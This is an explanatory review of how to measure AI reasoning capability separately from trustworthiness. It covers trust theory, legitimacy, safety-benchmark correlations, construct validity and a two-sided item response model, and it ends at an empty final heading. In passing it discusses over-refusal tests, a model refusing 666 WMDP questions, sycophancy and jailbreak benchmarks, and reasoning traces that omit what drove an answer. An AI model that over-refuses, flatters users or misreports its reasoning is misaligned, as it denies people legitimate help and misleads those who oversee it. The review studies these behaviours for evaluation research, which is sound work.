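# Measuring reasoning capability and trustworthiness separately in deployed AI decision systems

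## What is the difference between reasoning well and being trustworthy?

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence to make or support decisions about welfare payments, child protection, loans, medical care and hiring. People judge these systems on reasoning capability and trustworthiness. Reasoning capability is how well a system reaches correct conclusions or completes tasks when it tries to. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on a system, whether or not anyone does. Developers usually test capability with problems whose answers they already know. A high score doesn't establish whether the system had authority to act, whether anyone can find out what it did, or whether anyone can correct a mistake. Whether researchers can measure capability and trustworthiness separately is largely an empirical question, but it also depends on exactly what they set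 out to measure.

### The system and the model inside it

An AI decision system makes or carries out decisions that affect others. It consists of a model and the tools, rules, people and records around it. The model is only the trained component that turns an input, such as a case file, into an output, such as a score. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, Alglave (2026) gives the example of a grandmother who renews her passport through an AI agent. The model may propose the next step or choose a tool, while other software fetches the rules on photographs, saves her progress when she is interrupted, and files the form. Even if the model plans flawlessly, the system can still send her photograph to the wrong office. Alglave suggests that trust may therefore have less to do with the language model than with the whole system's architecture.

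People are part of the system too. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) discusses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores incoming calls about child maltreatment using hundreds of data elements. Above a certain score, an investigation is mandatory. Below it, a human screener decides, and the screener may know things the tool has no access to, such as that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other. A test of the score alone would miss that the same error leads to a mandatory investigation above the threshold, while a screener might catch it below.

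Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that developers retrain models and change interfaces or oversight procedures after release, while users keep relying on what they learned about an earlier version. They therefore treat trustworthiness as a property of the system in its context of use. They take this view from the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for logging, documentation, human oversight and accuracy in high-risk systems. On this view, a test result applies only to the configuration tested, at the time of the test.

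In this invented example, a benefits office has to choose between two systems that decide whether to stop a claimant's payments. System A is right in 94 of 100 test cases. It stops payments at once and keeps no usable record. System B is right in 88 of 100. It records the facts and the rule it applied, gives reasons, and delays each stop so an official can review it.

A is more accurate, with six mistakes to B's twelve. In the worst case, every mistake is a payment wrongly stopped. All six of A's mistakes take effect, but B's take effect only if reviewers miss them. If reviewers catch at least seven of B's mistakes, B harms fewer people than A; if they catch only five, it harms more. The accuracy figures don't show how many mistakes reviewers will catch. A's lead in accuracy is also less certain than it looks, because if each system had faced its own random sample of 100 cases, a 95% confidence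 interval for the six-point gap would run from about −2 to +14 points.

### Trust, reliance and the disputed extra

Trust is a person's attitude, a willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction for trust between people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a widely used account from management research, defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. A claimant may trust System A because its letters look official, and an official may distrust System B because it is slow. Neither attitude changes what the systems do, so a survey of trust cannot by itself establish that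 a system is trustworthy.

Trustworthiness is harder to define. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as Katherine Hawley puts it. Annette Baier gave the usual reason for adding this factor. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it breaks, but they are not betrayed, as they might be by a friend who fails to turn up.

Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness requires beyond reliability. Russell Hardin thought trustworthy people act from self-interest, taking others' interests into account because they want the relationship to last. As a counterexample, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Baier proposed goodwill, but people seem to trust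 strangers without presuming it. Others require moral integrity, or a readiness to treat someone's reliance on you as a reason to act. Margaret Urban Walker held that trustworthy people do what others may rightly expect of them, whether out of kindness or fear of a penalty. Hawley similarly held that being trustworthy means having a commitment and acting in accordance with it, whatever the motive. Andrew Kirton objected with the case of a shipwrecked sailor who trusted his rescuers to break their commitment to save the officers first, and felt betrayed when they kept it.

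The dispute matters for machines because several of these candidates require a mind. Dorsch and Deroy hold that a trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons. They conclude that AI can be reliable but never morally trustworthy, because it cannot recognise moral reasons as moral reasons. Developers, they argue, should aim for reliability and tell users how reliable their systems are. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) defend the notion of trustworthy AI, which Dorsch and Deroy would give up, in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. They concede, however, that a purely epistemic account of trust can hardly distinguish a trustworthy system from a merely reliable one.

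Accounts of trustworthiness that don't depend on motives are more useful for measurement. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines trustworthiness as the capability to uphold predefined commitments that ensure correct functioning, which an outsider can check without deciding whether a machine means well. However, a system can meet this definition simply because its owner promised little. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) partly address this weakness in *Justifiability and AI*. They argue that people can trust a system that is both reliable and justifiable. On the account of justifiability they favour, there must be an acceptable ethical case for how the system's use distributes expected benefits and harms. These accounts don't answer Dorsch and Deroy on moral trustworthiness, but they give researchers something to test in the meantime.

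Mayer and colleagues offered an older division that sets the philosophical dispute aside. In their account, a person judges another on ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the one who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable). Predictability is not enough, since a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable without being trustworthy. The three factors "may vary independently", meaning that they are separable, though not unrelated. For example, a potential mentor can be expert and honest yet have no attachment to the junior colleague, while a kind one may not know whom in the company to approach. Mayer and colleagues argued this from cases and earlier literature, and they were describing how people perceive each other. Their account is therefore a reason to look for separable factors in AI systems, but not evidence that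 they exist there.

Their scheme counts ability as one of the three factors in trustworthiness, which complicates any comparison of trustworthiness with capability. A benefits system that was right half the time would not deserve reliance however good its records were. The measurable question is whether the rest of trustworthiness varies separately from capability. Theorists have begun to treat such requirements as distinct. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), for example, presents a mathematical argument that being accurate and trusted is in fundamental tension with matching human reasoning. Arguments from definitions cannot, however, settle how the scores of real systems relate.

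### How researchers use the word

AI ethics researchers have not agreed on a definition of trustworthiness, which Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) call "a contested terrain" in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*. They searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of two conferences in the field, AIES and FAccT, found 241 articles containing the word "trustworthiness", and kept the 43 that did substantial work on it. The definitions fell under seven themes: transparency, auditing and compliance, the human-likeness that users perceive, ethical considerations such as fairness, effects on society, technical robustness, and the use of existing models such as that of Mayer and colleagues. The reviewers also checked the papers against the dimensions in an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, while safety and reliability, which the philosophers treat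 as the minimum, came up in three each.

Measurement was worse. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the field conflates trust with trustworthiness. It uses rating scales and observed reliance, which measure what users think and do, alongside technical metrics, with little theory to connect them. They found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the measure in 34 of the 43 papers, and five of the other nine relied on surveys. The sample was narrow because the papers came from two ethics conferences, and engineers who publish elsewhere may test more. The papers were also hard to code consistently. When the reviewers first coded a quarter of them independently, their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and they needed repeated discussion to reach 0.91.

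### Legitimacy, visibility and reversibility

Legitimacy concerns whether a decision was made with proper authority and by proper procedure, and whether it is answerable to those affected. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask why those in control of automated decision systems are entitled to make such decisions. They say theorists often confuse this question with public acceptance, or with other values such as fairness, accuracy and efficiency. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives an example close to the benefits office: a system may classify claims correctly while the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule. Legitimacy also depends partly on scope, the set of actions and targets that someone with authority has permitted. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes a different view and makes legitimacy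 depend on whether those subject to power can recognise it as rightfully exercised. That is close to perceived legitimacy, or whether people regard a decision as rightful, which surveys can measure. Perceived legitimacy can differ from legitimacy, since a popular decision may lack any legal basis. System B's reasons would help a claimant to object, but neither system's description establishes whether the office may let software stop payments at all.

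Visibility is whether others can find out what a system did and why, in time to act on it. Ferrario and Hatherley list ways that information about updates fails to reach users, and these apply equally to decisions. Perhaps nobody kept the information, as with System A. In other cases, it may be buried in technical documents, arrive too late for a clinician in the middle of acute care, or come in a form the reader cannot use. Even a full record can mislead. Many language models write out a reasoning trace, the text they produce while working towards an answer, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites evidence that this text can omit the features that drove the answer. Seeing how a system works also does not guarantee that it deserves trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent, otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donor organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car,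 a rule that would destroy trust because people can see it. Conversely, doctors have relied on paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because they trust the institutions that test drugs.

An action's effects are reversible if someone has the means and authority to restore the earlier state. Compensation makes up for an effect without restoring that state. If System A wrongly stops a claimant's payments in March, the office can reverse the loss of money by resuming them in April and paying the arrears. If her landlord evicted her in between, the arrears will not give her back the flat, and anything the office pays for that loss is compensation. System B's delay lets the reviewer catch the error before there is anything to reverse. The definition includes authority because a clerk who spots the mistake but cannot reopen the case cannot reverse its effects. Alglave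 likewise observes that redress needs legal and regulatory support as well as engineering.

This trio is one way to divide trustworthiness, but it is not an agreed standard. The EU's expert group on AI set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including privacy and fairness, which the trio omits. Alglave proposes ten "trust pillars", including provenance and a safe fallback to manual handling. The trio's members also overlap. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy, and on that view a system that fails on visibility also falls short on legitimacy. Anyone who scores the three separately has to decide where to count such a failure.

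### What it would mean to measure them separately

Reasoning capability and trustworthiness are both constructs, meaning properties that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators. A driving school has the same problem if it wants to know how skilful and how considerate its pupils are. It might measure skill with a parking test and an obstacle course, and consideration with an instructor's rating and a camera count of how often each pupil gives way to pedestrians. If pupils who park well also do well on the course, the school has evidence of convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same construct agree with one another. If parking scores correlate much more strongly with course scores than with the camera count, it has evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same one.

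Measures of two constructs can have discriminant validity even if the constructs are related. Suppose a driving school finds that pupils' parking scores correlate at 0.7 with their course scores, which also measure skill, and at 0.3 with their scores for giving way, which measure consideration (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Skilful pupils are then somewhat more considerate, but the school still has reason to report two marks. The choice of method can hide this distinction. If one instructor rates both qualities and favours confident pupils, the ratings will agree because they come from the same person, and skill and consideration will look like one quality.

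"Measured separately" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- **Scores diverge across many systems.** Systems that do well on capability tests are not reliably the ones that do well on tests of trustworthiness. Studies of correlations between benchmarks look for this. Systems A and B cannot show it, since any two points lie on a line.
- **One property can change while the other stays fixed.** An engineer could add a proper log to System A and leave its model alone. It would still be right in 94 of 100 cases, and its visibility would have improved. The comparison of A with B is much weaker evidence, because they differ in accuracy, records, reasons and delay all at once.
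- **Each measure adds predictive power.** Given a system's accuracy, a score for its records and review procedures would improve a forecast of some outcome that matters, such as how many claimants wrongly lose money and still lack it a month later.

Reasoning capability and trustworthiness can be separate properties even when their scores are correlated. If well-funded developers build both better models and better logs, the two scores will rise together across the market, but an engineer could still remove the log from any one product without changing its accuracy. Nor does a weak correlation show that the trustworthiness score measures a separate property, since a score that is mostly noise would also correlate weakly with capability while predicting nothing.

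## Do safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability?

Most of the evidence on whether trustworthiness scores diverge from capability scores comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use some benchmarks to test capability in areas such as mathematics or general knowledge, and others to test what they call safety, such as refusing harmful requests, avoiding social bias and keeping personal information private. Safety in this sense is only part of trustworthiness. The benchmarks discussed here test a model on its own, and none of them tests whether a decision had proper authority or whether anyone can inspect or undo it. They are still useful for the comparison because researchers have both capability and safety scores for dozens of models.

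### A capability score for each model

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers could raise safety scores simply by building more capable models. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They began with a table of results for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. If B is the rescaled table and w the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

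capability score(i) = B(i,1)·w(1) + B(i,2)·w(2) + … + B(i,12)·w(12)

This first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the further training that produces chat models, the first component accounted for 78.3%. A model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the rest, so a single number summarises most of the variation in scores.

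Ren and colleagues next scored the models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on that benchmark with their ranking on the capability score. The correlation is 100% if the rankings match and −100% if one reverses the other. They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, they noted that mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%, and that their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

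| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a language model rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer to a rival's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
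| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Jailbreaks (three kinds) | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

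*Correlations for chat models, from Ren and colleagues.*

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely linked to capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which developers use to test alignment with human preferences, are linked to it because people prefer competent answers. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. They suggested that this difference between knowledge and propensity might explain why some benchmarks were more closely linked to capability than others, but warned against relying on this kind of distinction without measuring it.

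The scoring rule can decide whether a benchmark tracks capability. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, has two parts. If p(c) is the share of correct answers among those the model gives with confidence c, then

Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c))

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term of the Brier score is zero for each. The second term is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other, so the more accurate model gets the lower, and therefore better, score. In the chat models' answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. Calibration error, which uses only the first term,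 correlated with accuracy at 20.1%.

A strong negative correlation with capability is as much a problem for separate measurement as a strong positive one. WMDP's questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security, and Ren and colleagues counted correct answers against the model, so more capable models tended to get worse safety scores. They worried that developers would pass off more capable models as safer ones, and a score like this can't be used that way. But a correlation of −87.5% still means that a model's capability score almost determines its place in the WMDP ranking.

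The 40% line also separates benchmarks less reliably than it appears to. By a standard approximation, if 26 independent models show a correlation of 40%, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to about 70%. Models from the same developer often resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. The difference between ETHICS and CrowS-Pairs is probably real, but benchmarks at 33% and 46% could easily switch order in another sample of models.

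### Do tests of the same concept agree?

A benchmark's low correlation with capability does not show what the benchmark measures, and Ren and colleagues noted that it does not necessarily make it a good benchmark. One way to find out what safety benchmarks measure is to compare them with each other. Psychologists have a design for this called the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Researchers measure each of several traits by each of several methods and compare all the correlations.

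The driving school in the earlier example could build one by having both an instructor and a roadside camera score its pupils on skill and on consideration. The correlations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Skill, instructor | Skill, camera | Consideration, instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill, camera** | 0.6 | | |
| **Consideration, instructor** | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| **Consideration, camera** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

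The instructor's and the camera's scores correlate at 0.6 on each trait (convergent validity), and the two traits correlate at only 0.2 when the methods differ (discriminant validity). When the instructor scores both traits, the correlation between them rises to 0.5, the kind of distortion the matrix helps researchers spot.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Researchers have not built a test of every concept in every format, so they could not fill a complete matrix. Instead, they grouped the benchmarks under four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. They then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups did.

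They first dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the middling one, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on the answer's format, which left 48. The instructions for bAbI, one of the latter four, asked for a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

Capability benchmarks in the same group mostly correlated with one another, but safety benchmarks often did not. Within the refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content) groups, correlations varied widely and were often near zero or negative. If a developer reports a score from one bias benchmark, another bias benchmark might therefore rank the same models differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. This fits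 the earlier results of Ren and colleagues, although for some of these concepts the correlation with capability is negative.

Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with other reasoning benchmarks. So a high score on a reasoning benchmark is good evidence that a model is capable in general, but weak evidence that it is good at reasoning in particular.

### One trait or two?

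Rankings compress thousands of answers into one position per model, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. They used a standard one-parameter item response model, which gives each AI model a trait level θ and each question a difficulty b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They fitted this twice for every pair of benchmarks, once with a single trait level for each AI model across both benchmarks and once with a separate level for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers during fitting and checked how well each version predicted them. They measured this with the AUC, which is the chance that a fitted model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the AUC rises by close to zero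 with two traits, one trait describes the pair about as well as two.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from two traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Ethics with capability | 0.012 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

*Results from Desai and colleagues.*

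Using two traits instead of one gave a smaller gain for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark (0.011) than for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016). If reasoning were a distinct trait that these benchmarks measured well, the first gain should be the larger one. A single trait fit an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark about as well as it fit two capability benchmarks. Using separate traits gave nearly three times as large a gain for two tests of the same safety concept as for two tests of the same capability concept. All of these gains are small, and the method assumes that each benchmark measures one thing, an assumption Desai and colleagues doubt in some cases.

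### The format of the test

Researchers can also use Campbell and Fiske's design to detect when two scores agree because of the testing method rather than the trait. Desai and colleagues found signs of this in the bias benchmarks, where a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed with each other more than two tests of gender bias did. If gender bias and racial bias were stable properties of models, the two gender tests should have agreed more.

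They then examined what predicted the correlation between any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Sharing a concept had a coefficient of 0.138, and sharing a format had one of 0.275. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a key exactly, and free answers that another language model judges. When they reduced format to whether a language model was the judge, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

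The second of these results is less secure than the size of its coefficient suggests. A language model judges the responses in every refusal benchmark in the analysis except one, but not in any of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. When format is defined only as whether a language model does the judging, it almost coincides with refusal, so a regression can hardly separate their effects. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from the SG-Bench collection, ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. This supports the format explanation, but it is only one benchmark. A better test would give the same models the same refusal questions in several formats.

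### When a bias score follows reasoning or knowledge

Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks belonged under a different concept. They took a benchmark's average correlation with the proposed group, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with its current group. A positive result favours the proposed group.

Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, came out at 0.15 in favour of reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and the score does not distinguish the two. Another cause may be that the accuracy figure averages these ambiguous questions with others whose text does supply the answer, which BBQ includes as a comparison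 rather than a test of bias. Ren and colleagues found that this second kind correlated with capability at 76.8%. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a commercial model.

The result for DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was 0.14 in favour of knowledge (0.05 to 0.24). The benchmark asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from attributes that include race and gender, and lowers its score when the predictions differ between groups. The correlation with knowledge is negative, possibly because a model that knows more about real inequality predicts larger differences and so scores worse.

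This case shows the limits of relabelling a benchmark by correlation. Suppose a lender uses such a model, and it marks an applicant down because people of her race earn less on average. Her complaint is the same whether the model relied on accurate statistics or a stereotype. Even if models do badly on the benchmark because of what they know, the benchmark may still measure something that is unfair to her. Deciding whether it does requires a definition of bias in lending, which a correlation can't provide.

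### Refusal and over-refusal

A model can refuse harmful requests by refusing many requests of all kinds, so researchers built tests of over-refusal, which contain harmless questions that look dangerous. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. Treating these two concepts as separate traits produced a larger gain than doing so for any other pair.

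Desai and colleagues treat refusal and over-refusal as a notable case of two concepts that do separate. The distinction matters to anyone choosing a model, because a refusal score alone would reward a model that refused every request. The evidence that two different traits lie behind the scores is weaker, because a single tendency to refuse would also raise one score and lower the other. They point out that the shared-trait fit cannot represent an inverse relation, so they reversed the scores of the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability. If they left the refusal and over-refusal scores as they were, part of the 0.062 comes from scoring one tendency in opposite directions.

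Over-refusal looks distinct from capability. Tests of whether OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, belonged under reasoning, knowledge or comprehension gave results from −0.62 to −0.52, clearly favouring its current label. Refusals can also distort benchmarks meant to measure something else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and because refusals counted as wrong answers, its score resembles that of a model that knows little about weapons.

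### What a correlation can establish

Two scores can rise together because both depend on a third factor. If each correlates at 0.8 with model size, they will correlate at 0.64 with each other even if they have nothing else in common. Ren and colleagues found that training compute predicted many safety scores about as well as the capability score did, at 81.6% for ETHICS and 79.8% for MT-Bench.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined the effect of model size on 19 reasoning and language tasks across 4,395 models. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters. Kearns also criticised the use of principal components as measures of capability because they do not account for measurement error. If an oddly worded prompt lowers some models' scores, the component treats the drop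 as a difference in ability. The same criticism applies to the capability score used by Ren and colleagues.

Kearns analyzed 19 tasks, none of which tested safety. In a conventional factor analysis, which allows for error, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. He argued that this factor was largely a stand-in for model size. In his preferred statistical model, which includes size and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But using the curve without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the single dominant factor seems to result at least as much from assuming straight-line relations as from leaving out size. His preferred model also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than principal components did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

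Two properties can differ even if their correlation remains high after such controls. Developers of safety techniques use WMDP to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. If a technique lowers a model's WMDP accuracy without changing its other scores, it has reduced hazardous knowledge separately from general capability, however strongly the two correlate across models on the market. Individual answers can also show differences that are not visible in model rankings. Desai and colleagues report that CALM, a bias benchmark, correlates at 0.57 with a reasoning benchmark on matching database records. Yet two separate traits predict answers on these benchmarks better than one shared trait does, by 0.063, which is about as large a gain as for refusal and over-refusal.

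Noise can also lower a correlation, and a standard formula gives the amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

where a score's reliability, in the statistician's sense, is the share of its variance that is not random error. Take a safety property that truly correlates at 0.8 with capability. If researchers measure capability without error and the safety score has a reliability of 0.25, they will observe 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4. A benchmark that is three-quarters noise would then sit exactly on the line that Ren and colleagues drew for a low correlation.

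Safety benchmarks probably disagree for reasons beyond noise. Desai and colleagues found that giving each benchmark its own trait improved predictions of hidden answers, which would not happen if the scores were mostly random. Models differ on these benchmarks in ways that persist from one question to the next. These differences may reflect a safety property or a habit of responding to a certain format.

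### When trustworthiness is an index

Convergent validity rests on the assumption that a construct produces its indicators, as a room's temperature produces the readings of the thermometers in it. If the thermometers disagree, at least one is faulty, and removing one does not change what the others measure. Some useful measures are instead made up of their indicators. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. Desai and colleagues cite it as a composite whose parts need not correlate. Leaving out breathing would change what the score measures, not just its precision.

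Many benchmarks try to measure composites. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and the reviewers classed 61.2% of the measured phenomena as composites. The benchmarks' creators defined what they were measuring in 78.2% of cases, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions, such as that of harmlessness, to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and their agreement on a sample coded twice was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect). Bean and colleagues advise researchers to identify the parts of a composite and measure each separately.

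Trustworthiness seems to combine separate properties, as the Apgar score does, rather than being a single quantity like temperature. An office can keep excellent records of decisions it had no authority to make, or have full authority over a decision that nobody can undo. Weak correlations between scores for legitimacy, visibility and reversibility would therefore not count against the idea of trustworthiness. But two tests of the same property, such as whether an outsider can reconstruct a decision, should rank systems similarly. If they don't, at least one of them is measuring something else.

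Researchers can also use this argument to excuse bad measurement, because anyone whose tests fail to agree can call the result an index. To prevent this, they should name the parts before collecting data, say why each belongs, and check whether the total predicts an outcome that matters, such as how many wrongly stopped payments remain uncorrected after a month. They also have to choose how to weight the parts. Under a plain average, perfect records and easy reversal could make up for a system's lack of legal authority, which few courts would accept. Setting a minimum standard for each part avoids this problem, but it produces a list of passes and failures instead of a single score.

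An index that includes accuracy will also correlate with capability by construction. If an index averages four independent parts with equal variance, and one of them is accuracy, it will correlate with accuracy at 1/√4, or 0.5. That is above the 40% line, even though the other three parts are unrelated to accuracy. Researchers therefore have to leave accuracy out of the index or compare each of the other parts with capability separately.

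## Can what a system tends to do be measured apart from what it can do?

Correlations between benchmarks are calculated across many models, so they can't show whether one system's conduct can change while its abilities stay the same. A model may be able to tell that a benefits claim lacks a document and still decide the claim without it. Its ability to notice the gap is a capability, and its tendency to decide anyway is a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the statistics that researchers already use for abilities to estimate propensities.

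### Why a tendency needs a different curve

The standard item response model adds a slope a to the ability θ and difficulty b in the version that Desai and colleagues used. The slope sets how sharply a question separates more able systems from less able ones:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time with a slope of 1 and 95% of the time with a slope of 3. More ability raises the chance of success whatever the slope.

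For many tendencies, the best level lies between the extremes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so a system meant to maximise the expected payout should take the 50% chance of $30. A reckless system would take the $500 gamble, and an overcautious one would take the $10. If θ stands for risk aversion, the ideal on the standard curve can only be extreme recklessness or extreme caution.

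### The two-sided model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A system will probably succeed if its propensity lies between them. For the gamble the limits are −3 and 1, on a scale where 0 is neutral and positive numbers mean aversion to risk. One logistic curve rises around the lower limit and another falls around the upper limit. Multiplying them gives a hill:

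P(success) = σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The top of this hill, at the midpoint of the interval, is always lower than 1. With a slope of 1 it reaches only 0.78 for the gamble, and it is lower still for narrower intervals. But a system with exactly the right propensity should not often fail just because the interval is narrow. A narrow interval should mean only that few propensities lead to success. Suppose a system that likes red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red produces the wrong choice, whereas if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A system with no colour preference should choose correctly in both cases.

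Dividing the formula by its peak value brings the top up to 1, but it also lifts the probability at the limits. For the gamble, the probability there would be 0.63, and for an interval one unit wide it would be 0.94. The limits would then no longer mark the point where success is as likely as failure, which is what difficulty means in the standard model. To prevent this, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the curve steeper when the interval is narrow. If r is half the interval's width, the final model is

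a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

At the midpoint both curves equal σ(a′r), so the probability is exactly 1. At the limits it is close to one half, and with a slope of 1 it always lies between 0.50 and 0.57.

For the gamble, r is 2, the adjusted slope is about 1.65 and the divisor is about 0.93. The model then gives these probabilities:

| Risk aversion θ | Rising curve | Falling curve | Probability of choosing correctly |
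|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

*Calculated from the formula, with limits of −3 and 1 and a slope of 1.*

The row for 0 looks wrong because a system that neither seeks nor avoids risk should always take the option with the highest expected payout, yet the model predicts that it will fail one time in ten. This happens because the hill-shaped curve is symmetrical and has to peak at the interval's midpoint, −1, even when the ideal propensity lies elsewhere in the interval.

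The standard ability model is a special case. A system can't have too much ability, so the upper limit can go to infinity. As it does, r grows, e^(1/r) approaches 1 and the adjusted slope approaches a. The falling curve and the divisor also approach 1, which leaves σ(a(θ − l)), the standard model with the lower limit as the difficulty.

The two-sided model could also represent a single tendency to refuse, which refusal and over-refusal scores may both reflect. A system responds correctly to a harmful request if this tendency is above some lower limit, and to a harmless request if it is below some upper limit.

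### Finding a system's place on the scale

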